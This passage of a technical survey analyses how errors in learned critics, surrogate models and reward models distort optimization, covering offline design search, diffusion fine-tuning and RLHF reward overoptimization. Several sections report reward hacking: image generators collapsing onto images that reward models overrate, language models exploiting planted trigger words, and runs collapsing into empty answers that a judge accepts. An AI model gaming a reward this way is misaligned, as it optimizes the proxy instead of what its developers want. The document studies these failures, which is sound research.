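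Balduzzi and Ghifary responded by training a separate network to output the slope. Their method makes small random changes to the action and fits the resulting changes in value with a linear function, whose coefficients estimate the slope. In one test, the policy predicted the torques at a robot's seven joints, and its reward was the negative distance from the correct answer. The distance only places the answer somewhere on a sphere around the guess, so improving the policy also requires the slope, which gives the direction to move. The method was competitive with ordinary supervised learning, which trains on the correct torques.

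D'Oro and Jaśkowski proved that the error in the policy gradient is at most

(K/(1 − γ)) · average ‖∇ₐQ̂ − ∇ₐQ‖

where K limits the size of ∇_θπ. The critic's error in value doesn't appear in this bound. They therefore trained a critic to reduce the slope, with respect to the action, of its temporal-difference error. This slope depends on how the action affects the next state, so they also needed a learned, differentiable model of the robot's dynamics, which adds a bias of its own. Training on the slope alone tended to end in degenerate solutions, for reasons they could not identify, so they kept the usual value error as a second term with a weight of 0.2. Over the first 100,000 steps on simulated robots, their method learned at least as fast as three alternatives on every task. One of these differed only in using the usual value error, so the slope term probably explains the improvement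 over that alternative.

It is also possible to avoid differentiating the critic. Saglam and Kalogerias compare its values at the chosen action and at a nearby one, and estimate the slope as the average of

u · (Q̂(s, a + σu) − Q̂(s, a))/σ

where u is a list of standard Gaussian random numbers and σ sets the size of the change. For an action with p components, the error in the policy gradient is then at most a constant times

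√p · (ε/σ + Gσ)

Here ε is the critic's typical error in value around the chosen action, and G is an upper bound on how fast the true slope changes. A larger σ averages out the critic's irregularities but also blurs the true slope. The best choice, σ = √(ε/G), makes the bracket equal 2√(εG), so the slope error again falls with the square root of the score error, but this time only the true function has to be smooth. For example, σ = 0.01 removes almost all of the ripple from the sine term. On standard simulated control tasks, the method matched the leading algorithms and often outperformed them.

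Sometimes even the true slope is useless. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) consider a reward of 1 for actions within a narrow range around 0.5 and 0 for all others. The true slope is zero except at the edges of the range, where it doesn't exist, and a critic trained on this reward in the usual way had erratic slopes. They make the critic's training target average the future value over random changes to the policy's next action. For example, suppose the range is 0.45 to 0.55, the current action is 0.2, and the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of landing in the range then rises at a rate of about 0.48 as the action increases, which gives a usable slope in the right direction. Their method was competitive with the standard DDPG algorithm on ordinary rewards and clearly better on most tasks with rewards cut into discrete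 steps.

### Climbing a learned model of a design's quality

To improve a design x, such as the shape of a robot or the composition of a superconductor, chemists and engineers fit a surrogate model to past measurements and change x directly by gradient ascent on the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate approximates the evaluator g(x), which is a laboratory measurement or a slow simulation.

A surrogate can be accurate on all the available data and still lead the search to poor designs. Suppose a design has one adjustable number, x, and its real quality is x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5. If all the measured designs lie between x = 0 and x = 0.2, the line 0.8x + 0.005 fits them with an error of at most 0.005. But ascent on the line keeps increasing x past the real peak. At x = 1, the line predicts a quality of 0.805, while the real quality is 0. More flexible surrogates can err in either direction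 outside their data, and ascent moves the design towards regions where they overestimate quality.

Most remedies make the surrogate's predictions more conservative away from the data, for instance by lowering them for designs that gradient ascent reaches. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes predictions that change a lot when the surrogate's parameters change slightly. Adding this penalty to existing methods improved their results by up to 9.6%. The penalty uses the gradient with respect to the surrogate's parameters, so it doesn't directly make the gradient with respect to the design more accurate.

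Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, derived a bound that connects this slope to lost performance. Take m steps of ascent on the real function and m on the surrogate, from the same starting design and with the same step size λ. Let e be the surrogate's largest slope error anywhere, ℓ the real function's steepest slope, and L the limit on how fast that slope changes. Each step adds at most λe to the distance between the two designs and multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 + λL. The surrogate's final design is therefore worse than the other by at most

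mλℓ(1 + λL)^(m−1) · e

With ℓ = L = 1 and λ = 0.01, this is 2.7e after 100 steps and about 200,000e after 1,000. Such growth is possible because two searches that start near a ridge can end on different hills after a tiny disagreement. If the real function is a single rounded hill and the steps are small enough, the exponential factor disappears. The error floor for biased gradient descent has no such factor because it limits the slope where training ends and doesn't compare two runs.

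Hoang and colleagues set λ to at most 1/m, which keeps the bound below ℓeᴸ · e however many steps the search takes. But this also limits the total distance the search can travel to the value of the surrogate's steepest slope, so part of the guarantee comes from staying near the start. Also, e is the largest error over all possible designs, including those far from any data, so no dataset can establish it.

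Past measurements contain no slopes to train on, but they do contain differences in quality between designs. The difference between two designs equals the real function's slope integrated along the line between them. Hoang and colleagues estimate this integral from the surrogate's slope at six points on the line, and train the surrogate so that the estimate matches the measured difference. They arrange the designs in sequences of rising quality, so that the lines resemble an optimizer's path. This training would penalize a ripple like the sine term, because the ripple would make the slopes at the six points very wrong even when the scores at both ends are nearly correct.

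They tested the method on Design-Bench, a standard set of design problems. Each method started from 128 known designs and returned 128 new ones. The table gives the real quality of the best and the median new design, on a scale where 1 is the quality of the best design in a larger, hidden dataset.

| Task | Plain ascent, best | Gradient matching, best | Plain ascent, median | Gradient matching, median |
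|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's shape | 0.271 | 0.931 | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| D'Kitty robot's shape | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.887 |
| Hopper robot's controller | 0.780 | 1.572 | 0.089 | 0.393 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.732 | 0.641 | 0.439 |
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.510 | 0.594 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.720 |

Gradient matching helped a lot on two of the robots, but plain ascent gave better median designs for superconductors and better best and median designs for the longer DNA sequences. Compared with nine other methods, gradient matching had the best average rank for both best and median designs. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients, ranked second for best designs but second to last for median designs. As with D'Oro and Jaśkowski's critic, it usually helped to fit values as well as gradients, and adding an ordinary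 value loss improved the results on four of the six tasks.

Gradient matching needs a lot of data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a surrogate's gradient error rose significantly when it trained on a small fraction of 8,000 samples from a test function. To address this, the researchers generate many artificial functions that resemble the available measurements, train the surrogate to match the gradients of all of them, and then fine-tune it on the real data. This method outperformed the existing ones on small datasets.

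When the real function can run during optimization, the surrogate only has to supply slopes. In *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025) use the real system in the forward pass and the surrogate in the backward pass, as Wright and colleagues did with their optical classifier. Their training method starts from the same integral but simplifies it. Integrating a surrogate's slope exactly along a line gives the difference between its scores at the two ends, so they train the surrogate to reproduce the differences in output between each input and its nearest neighbours. This method needs no slopes during training, but it offers little protection against a ripple, since the sine term changes any difference by at most 0.02. The method mainly improves slopes measured over distances similar to those between neighbours.

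On simulated networks of coupled oscillators, with 1,000 training examples, training the surrogate on differences instead of values reduced its slope error by more than 27% for 7 inputs and more than 20% for 10. Momeni and colleagues then used the surrogates to steer the 10-input network towards a target state, retraining them during the search. After 200 steps, the remaining error was 0.131 with the value-trained surrogate, 0.081 with the difference-trained one and 0.048 with exact gradients. Adding one run of the real system near the current input at each step reduced the error to 0.114 with the value-trained surrogate and 0.066 with the difference-trained one.

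On an amplifier circuit, 50 steps with the difference-trained surrogate gave a better design than 200 with the value-trained one. On an optical system with 3,600 settings, the final error was 0.090 with the difference-trained surrogate and 0.117 with the value-trained one. Bayesian optimization, a standard method that chooses each new trial from predicted values and their uncertainty, reached 0.103. Across the three tasks, the difference-trained surrogate needed 50% to 70% fewer runs of the real system to match the value-trained one.

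### Image generators trained through a reward model

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of, say, 50 steps, using the same network each time. The reward model that scores the finished image is also a network, so backpropagation can compute how each of the generator's parameters affects the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way. With a reward model that rates how attractive an image is, training was more than 200 times faster than with a policy-gradient method. The policy-gradient method uses only the score of each image, whereas backpropagation also uses how the score would change with every pixel.

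*ImageReFL* (2025) explains that most implementations don't backpropagate through the early steps, because doing so takes too much computation and memory. Clark and colleagues found that this shortcut also improved the results. They used two reward models, HPSv2 and PickScore, both trained on people's choices between pairs of images. The table shows average HPSv2 scores on test prompts.

| Reward model used in training | Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
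|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.2695 |
| HPSv2 | All 50 | 0.3033 |
| HPSv2 | Last 10 | 0.3431 |
| HPSv2 | Last 1 | 0.3467 |
| PickScore | Last 1 | 0.2875 |

Differentiating only the last step leaves out the parameters' effect on the other 49 steps, so it gives a biased gradient even of the proxy's own score. This gradient was almost at right angles to gradients taken through more than 30 steps, but it trained the generator better. Clark and colleagues attribute this to gradients growing explosively as they passed back through more steps. Shortening the largest gradients closed only part of the gap. Like the slope of the sine term, the exact slope of a long chain of computations can be a poor guide because it holds only over a tiny distance.

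The last row of the table comes closest to an independent judgement, because HPSv2 had no part in that training. The HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, less than a quarter of the 0.077 gained by training on HPSv2 itself. Changing the prompts matters much less, since training on HPSv2 with a different set still gave a score of 0.3332. Much of the gain was therefore specific to the reward model that supplied the gradient. HPSv2 isn't fully independent, because both reward models are fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H and may share its errors. The results don't show how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

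Clark and colleagues' generators improved at first but later produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Some added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes over-detailed images with fine-grained noise after training through ImageReward, another model of human preferences. In *DiT-Air* (2025), HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, and the developers stopped training early to limit this problem.

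*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes such reward hacking to applying the same reward at every denoising step. That can't be the whole explanation, since Clark and colleagues saw the collapse even when they differentiated only the last step. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that reward hacking is inevitable without restrictions on training. The usual restriction is a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), the penalty slowed training, but runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards.

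It is hard to say how much of this comes from wrong slopes. If a reward model gives a bad image a high score, the score itself is wrong, and a policy gradient method could find the same image, though more slowly. We also can't compare the slopes directly with people's opinions, because people can't say how their opinion would change with each pixel. One of Clark and colleagues' failed experiments suggests that the slopes are irregular. They added a little noise to a finished image, had the generator remove it, and reused the reward model's slope from the first image for the second. Training was unstable and the generator learned little, possibly because the slope differed even between two such similar images.

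Some rewards have no usable gradient, so researchers build a differentiable substitute. Clark and colleagues wanted market scenes without people, so they penalized the scores that an object detector gave to the words "person" and "people", and the trained generator produced only vegetables. They also wanted images that compress well, so they wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and decompression and rewarded images that changed little in this process. The amount of change is related to file size but doesn't measure it. The generator learned to make simple pictures on plain backgrounds. When they reversed the reward and trained for too long, it covered its images in harsh texture and drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

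## How an error in the reward distorts the policy gradient

The scorer can distort a policy gradient only through wrong scores. A policy gradient never uses the scorer's slope, so the irregular slopes that can mislead an image generator don't affect it. The harm from a wrong score depends on how often the policy gives the scored response, which changes during training.

### The bias of a policy gradient

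Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the evaluator's score for response y and r̂(y) the proxy's. The policy's average score from the evaluator is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all responses. The derivative of π(y) is π(y)∇log π(y), so the true gradient is

average r(y)∇log π(y)

where the average is over the policy's own responses. The proxy gradient has r̂ in place of r, and subtracting the true gradient gives

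bias = average (r̂(y) − r(y))∇log π(y)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so ∇log π(y) averages to zero under the policy, and an error that is the same for every response doesn't change the expected gradient. A reward model that scores every response three points too high therefore gives the same expected gradient as the evaluator. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward model can also score easy questions much too high without distorting the gradient, as long as the error is the same for every response to a given question. The KL penalty also cancels when we subtract one gradient from the other, provided that the evaluator's objective includes it.

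Write e for the error r̂ − r. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

‖bias‖ ≤ sd(e) · G

Here sd(e) is the standard deviation of the error and G is the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y), both over the policy's current responses. Shang and colleagues use a similar bound for wrong scores confined to a set of responses with total probability p. Their bound is proportional to p, so an error on a response that the policy never gives has no effect on the gradient.

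Random mistakes are a mild case. Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an automatic checker randomly accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the correct ones. Its average score for a response is a + (1 − a − b)r. The constant a drops out of the gradient, so the bias is purely relative and the true gradient is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = b = 20%, the gradient is 60% of its proper length. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives this factor for a variant of GRPO that does not divide scores by their standard deviation. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training moves towards correct answers when the factor is positive and away from them when it is negative. A KL penalty can make the effect of these mistakes permanent, because they weaken the reward signal but not the penalty.

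### A policy with three responses

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose a policy chooses among three responses and has one adjustable logit for each, which the softmax function turns into a probability. The evaluator scores the responses 0, 1 and −1. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2, so its only error is to rate the worst response as the best. Training starts with probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01.

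The evaluator's average is 0.29 and the proxy's is 0.32, so by the earlier formula, π(y)(score − average), the two gradients are

true: (−0.200, 0.213, −0.013)

proxy: (−0.221, 0.204, 0.017)

Their cosine is 0.99, an angle of about 7°. The proxy gradient has the wrong sign for the third response, but that entry is tiny because the policy rarely gives that response. The table shows training on exact proxy gradients with a step size of 1.

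| Step | Probabilities | Proxy's average | Evaluator's average | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69, 0.30, 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.08, 0.92, 0.007 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| about 140 | 0.005, 0.991, 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| about 300 | 0.01, 0.79, 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.59 | −1.0 |
| limit | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | – |

By about step 300, the proxy gradient points almost exactly opposite to the true gradient, although neither scorer has changed. The bias has grown from 13% to 149% of the true gradient's length. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the bias's length is 0.20 at the start, when the actual length is 0.04, and 0.70 near step 300, when the actual length is 0.67.

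This failure would be hard to notice in time. The evaluator's average score stays above 0.97 from about step 50 to step 250, which looks like convergence, and then drops below zero within roughly 70 steps. The probability of the bad response gives no early warning either, because it falls below 0.4% before it starts to climb. The second response has to displace the first before the third, which has a higher proxy score, can displace the second.

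Testing the reward model at the start would also be reassuring, because it correctly ranks 95% of pairs of different responses drawn from the initial policy. For pairs drawn from the policy near step 300, it ranks only 5% correctly. Real checkers can deteriorate in a similar way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic rewards, describes a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger.

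### Low training error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) relates a reward model's average error on its training data to regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score. The paper proves that if the training data cover every possibility, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are some realistic data distributions for which a policy can be optimal under a reward model with that error and still have high regret. The paper finds similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model.

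With a single prompt, both parts take only a few lines to prove. Let the evaluator's scores lie between 0 and 1, let D(y) be the share of response y in the training data, and let ε be the average absolute error on those data. If optimization picks a response y′ instead of the best one, y*, the proxy must rate y′ at least as highly. The evaluator's loss is then at most |e(y*)| + |e(y′)|, so

regret ≤ ε / (smallest D(y))

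With a million equally common responses, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.0000001. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token responses, so the theorem's guarantee that a small enough average error keeps regret low has no practical value for text.

A proxy can rate a worthless response just above the best one and still have an average error of at most ε, if the worthless response makes up less than a fraction ε of the data. The policy that maximizes this proxy has a regret of 1, the worst possible. If there are more than 1/ε worthless responses, at least one must be that rare, however carefully people collect the data. With an average error of 1%, 101 worthless responses are enough.

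The gradient bound applies only to the next step. A small bias now doesn't limit the final regret, because sd(e) can grow as the policy changes. The regret theorem describes where optimization can end, but it doesn't establish whether training will ever find the bad response, or how much the evaluator's score will improve before that happens.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that follows the error through training. The gap between the proxy's average score and the evaluator's is at most

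C · √(mean squared error on the reward model's training data)

C² is the average, over the policy's current responses, of how many times as common each one is as in the training data. If those data came from the initial policy in the three-response example, the square root in the bound is 0.3. C rises from 1 at the start to about 2.5 near step 300 and to 10 in the limit, where the bound of 3 equals the actual gap. Because the bound is on the gap in scores, a harmless constant error would raise it too.

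These are worst cases, and some proxies help. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza et al., 2025) gives sufficient conditions under which proxy feedback reduces the expert data needed to learn the right policy.

### Which errors do harm

Shang and colleagues examine the path that training takes. Their policy is a linear softmax, in which every response has a fixed list of features φ(y) and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. For very small steps along the exact gradient, the logit of y changes at the rate

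π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + the sum over other responses z of π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The advantage A(y) is the amount by which the proxy's score for y exceeds the policy's current average. If the features of different responses are orthogonal and of length 1, only π(y)A(y) remains. A response's probability therefore rises quickly only if the response is fairly common and its proxy score is above average.

From this Shang and colleagues derive a sorting of reward errors:

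| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end at the bad response |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | Harmful: training can stall at the bad response |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Benign, unless it is the best response |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
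| A mediocre response gets a low score and is more common than the best one | Beneficial: training can reach the best response sooner |

Under exact gradients, the proxy's average score only rises, so a response that starts below the average stays below it and tends to lose probability. In the three-response example, a proxy score of 0 instead of −1 for the worst response would have done little harm, because the initial average would have been 0.30.

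For rare responses, they prove a bound. Suppose that the proxy is wrong by at most Δ, and only on a set of responses whose initial probability is at most

(2ε/Δ) · e^(−10B²T)

B is the length of the longest feature vector, and T is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). Up to time T, the policy trained on the proxy then stays within ε of the one trained on the evaluator, so the probabilities they give any set of responses differ by at most ε. The proof bounds how fast the set's probability can grow, and then how far the resulting bias can push the two runs apart.

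Because of the exponential, the guarantee covers only very short training times unless the set starts out extremely improbable. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the set's initial probability must be below 0.0000045 for T = 1, and below about 2 × 10⁻²³ for T = 5. The bound is pessimistic, since in the three-response example a badly overrated response with an initial probability of 1% did no visible harm for well over a hundred units of time. But that response eventually dominated the policy, so some time limit is unavoidable, and an error on a rare response can be considered harmless only for a planned length of training.

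### Why underrating a mediocre response can help

Some errors in the reward are surprisingly beneficial, because training on the evaluator's own scores can stall. Suppose the best response has a true score of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and the remaining responses all score −1. The average is then 0. With orthogonal features of length 1, the logit of the best response grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the logit of the mediocre one grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast, so that response soon has almost all the probability. The average is then close to 0.8, the advantage of the best response has shrunk to 0.2, and its probability is lower than at the start, so training stalls.

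If the proxy instead scores the mediocre response at −1, the average becomes −0.9, the best response's logit grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre response's logit falls. In simulations with these scores, Shang and colleagues found that the policy went straight to the best response. When trained on the true scores, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response, and it took longer to reach the best one when that response's initial probability was lower.

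They also prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large. If p is the initial probability of the best response, training takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13) with the true scores, and at most a constant times p^(−1) with the mediocre response marked down. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring the constants, it is about 2.9 when p is one in a million, though the actual ratio of training times may be larger.

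The result depends on the features. In another of their simulations, the probabilities and scores were the same but the best response had a feature vector of length 1.5. The second term in the logit equation then makes a large difference:

| Features of the best and the mediocre response | Initial growth rate of the best response's logit |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.11 |
| Opposed (inner product −1.06) | −0.31 |
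| Similar (inner product 1.06) | 0.54 |

When the features of the mediocre and best responses are opposed, making the mediocre response more likely makes the best one less likely, and Shang and colleagues prove that for some starting points training never gets past the mediocre score. When the features are similar, rewarding the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely. If they are similar enough, marking the mediocre response down can keep training from ever reaching the best one, so an error that helps when the features are opposed becomes harmful. A nearly complete proof probably has a lot in common with a complete one, but a polite refusal to answer may have little in common with a good answer. A mediocre response's score therefore isn't enough to determine whether marking it down helps.

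Shang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with prompts that required each response to meet two formal constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward could teach it both. When it initially met the two about equally often, either reward tended to work. In some cases, though, one constraint started out much easier, and the model still learned both quickly from half points but failed under the strict reward. This happened especially when the model almost never met both constraints at first, because the strict reward then had almost nothing to reinforce.

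### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. For the earlier three responses, with initial probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, a proxy with scores of 0, 0.01 and −1 ranks all three pairs correctly. But its gradient is 1/24 as long as the true one and at an angle of 86° to it, because it mostly suppresses a response that the policy hardly ever gives. The earlier proxy, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, ranks only one of the three pairs correctly, but its initial gradient is nearly perfect. With enough training, the accurate proxy would still lead to the better policy, because its optimum is the right one.

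Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this through reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy's scores over the policy's own responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that limits the bias by sd(e) also limits the whole proxy gradient by sd(r̂), so if the proxy gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses, the gradient is almost zero. They prove that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient can't recover quickly. The time needed to raise the average score by a given amount, under the evaluator or the proxy, is at least a constant times

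(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This is only a minimum training time. If the constant stays the same, cutting the reward variance a thousandfold raises the minimum tenfold, but the actual training time need not rise in proportion. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks nearly every pair of responses incorrectly trains it fast if it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

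The best reward model for training depends on the policy, because reward variance does. Suppose that one reward model gives a high score only to good response A, and another only to good response B. A policy that sometimes produces A and almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces B and almost never A.

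To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used ArmoRM as the evaluator. They built five reward models from different mixtures of training data, and a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. On a common scale, the squeezed model's scores had a variance of 0.11, and the other models' scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The squeezed model ranked every pair of the policy's own responses as ArmoRM did, while the others matched ArmoRM on 59% to 66% of pairs. Training with the squeezed model raised ArmoRM's score significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

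For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM, whose reward variance was only 0.26. In longer runs, the evaluator's score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Across the six reward models, the evaluator's gain after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful, because there were only six models and the squeezed model was an extreme case by design.

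Reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, as the bias bound would suggest. Among four publicly available reward models, the best one depended on the initial policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the evaluator's score did not rise to match.

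Initial variance doesn't reliably predict training speed on its own either. In the example with the mediocre response, the true scores start with a variance of 0.82 and the distorted scores with only 0.19, but the policy trains faster on the distorted scores. The variance under the true scores falls sharply once the policy has settled on the mediocre response. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem.

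### How well the theory predicts results

If some errors are harmless, a test that ignores them should better predict the outcome of training. Standard accuracy counts an error whenever a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training should then make that response less likely anyway. Measuring this requires sampling from the policy, but takes far less computation than training it.

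Shang and colleagues compared the two measures on the four language models and 13 reward models whose training runs they had scored with ArmoRM. The harm-aware measure usually had a higher correlation with the evaluator's gain, and choosing the reward model with the best harm-aware accuracy lost less of the achievable gain. But no correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative. The results were similar when a GPT model, instead of ArmoRM, judged the trained policies. The correlations were negative when the measures were computed on RewardBench2, a public test set, instead of on the training prompts.

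They also tried giving less weight to pairs of responses that the policy was unlikely to produce. The theory implies that this should help, but it helped only inconsistently. So the theory seems to identify some of the errors that matter, but it is far from giving usable forecasts. This may be partly because rankings don't show how much better one response is than another.

### One prompt, exact gradients and linear scores

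The theorems about harmful and beneficial errors assume one prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax. Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time holds for language models in general, but their comparisons between reward models assume a separate logit for every response. All these results also assume very small steps.

The restriction to one prompt matters because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If a scorer reverses right and wrong on one prompt, training on that prompt alone must end at a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a separate test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct, evidently because the correctly scored questions outweighed the others. It learned nothing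 when half the rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the simple formula predicts only slower learning, so the formula leaves out something about the model or the training method.

Sharing can also do harm. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so an error on one hardly matters. But a reward model that overrates a style, such as a confident opening phrase, errs on a large set of responses that share features, and their contributions to the logit equation add up. In controlled arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that contained a trigger. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage tracked the product of the trigger's initial frequency and the advantage it conferred, which is π(y)A(y) in the linear theory. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the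 model did not learn to exploit it.

Exact gradients include every possible response, however rare, but real training learns only from the responses it samples. If a flaw in the scorer affects one response in a million and a run samples 256,000 responses, the chance of sampling at least one affected response is about 23%, assuming the flaw's frequency doesn't change. The same training setup can therefore succeed or fail by chance. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language model trained against a judge that only accepted or rejected answers, five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Sampling doesn't remove the attraction to mediocre responses, however. When Shang and colleagues repeated their simulations with one sampled response per update, training stalled in the same way.

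The linear softmax also keeps each response's features fixed, whereas training a neural network changes them. Two responses that seem unrelated at first may later share features, which would change the sign of their influence on each other. Whether an error is benign or beneficial therefore depends on the current features and probabilities, and may change during training.

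## What stronger judges find when a smaller reward model is optimized

The three-response example shows how training on a flawed reward model can lower the evaluator's scores, but it does not show how soon this happens with a real language model. Measuring that requires an evaluator that can score thousands of responses at every stage of training. People are too slow and expensive for this, so researchers usually use a large model instead.

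In the experiment that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, a large, frozen model labels comparisons, and smaller proxy models learn from them. A policy then trains on one proxy's scores. The large model scores the policy too, but its scores don't affect the training. Because the large model supplied the proxy's labels, a policy that scores well with the proxy and badly with the large model must be benefiting from the proxy's errors.

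The evaluator is usually much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. In a common variant, the evaluator takes no part in the labelling. For instance, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracking the gap between their scores.

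### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used this design to compare two ways of optimizing against a proxy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. Either way, the distribution of responses moves away from the initial policy, and the KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n it is

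KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Write d for √KL and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. The gold score then follows these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. In both curves, α describes the improvement and β describes how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Both curves are fairly flat near the top. At twice the peak's divergence, a policy keeps 83% of the peak gain with best-of-n and 92% with reinforcement learning.

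Both formulas were fitted to data, not derived from theory, and the second can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Among responses whose proxy score is s above average, the gold score is then above average by

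s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every improvement in the proxy's score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall they observed comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A systematic error present from the start, like the one in the three-response example, would also make the gold score fall.

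One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, though, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

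Larger proxies gave higher peak scores. With the amount of data fixed, β fell steadily as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while α for reinforcement learning stayed the same. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data helped. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, though training four times on the same ones changed nothing.

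Adding a KL penalty to the reward raised the proxy score at any given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

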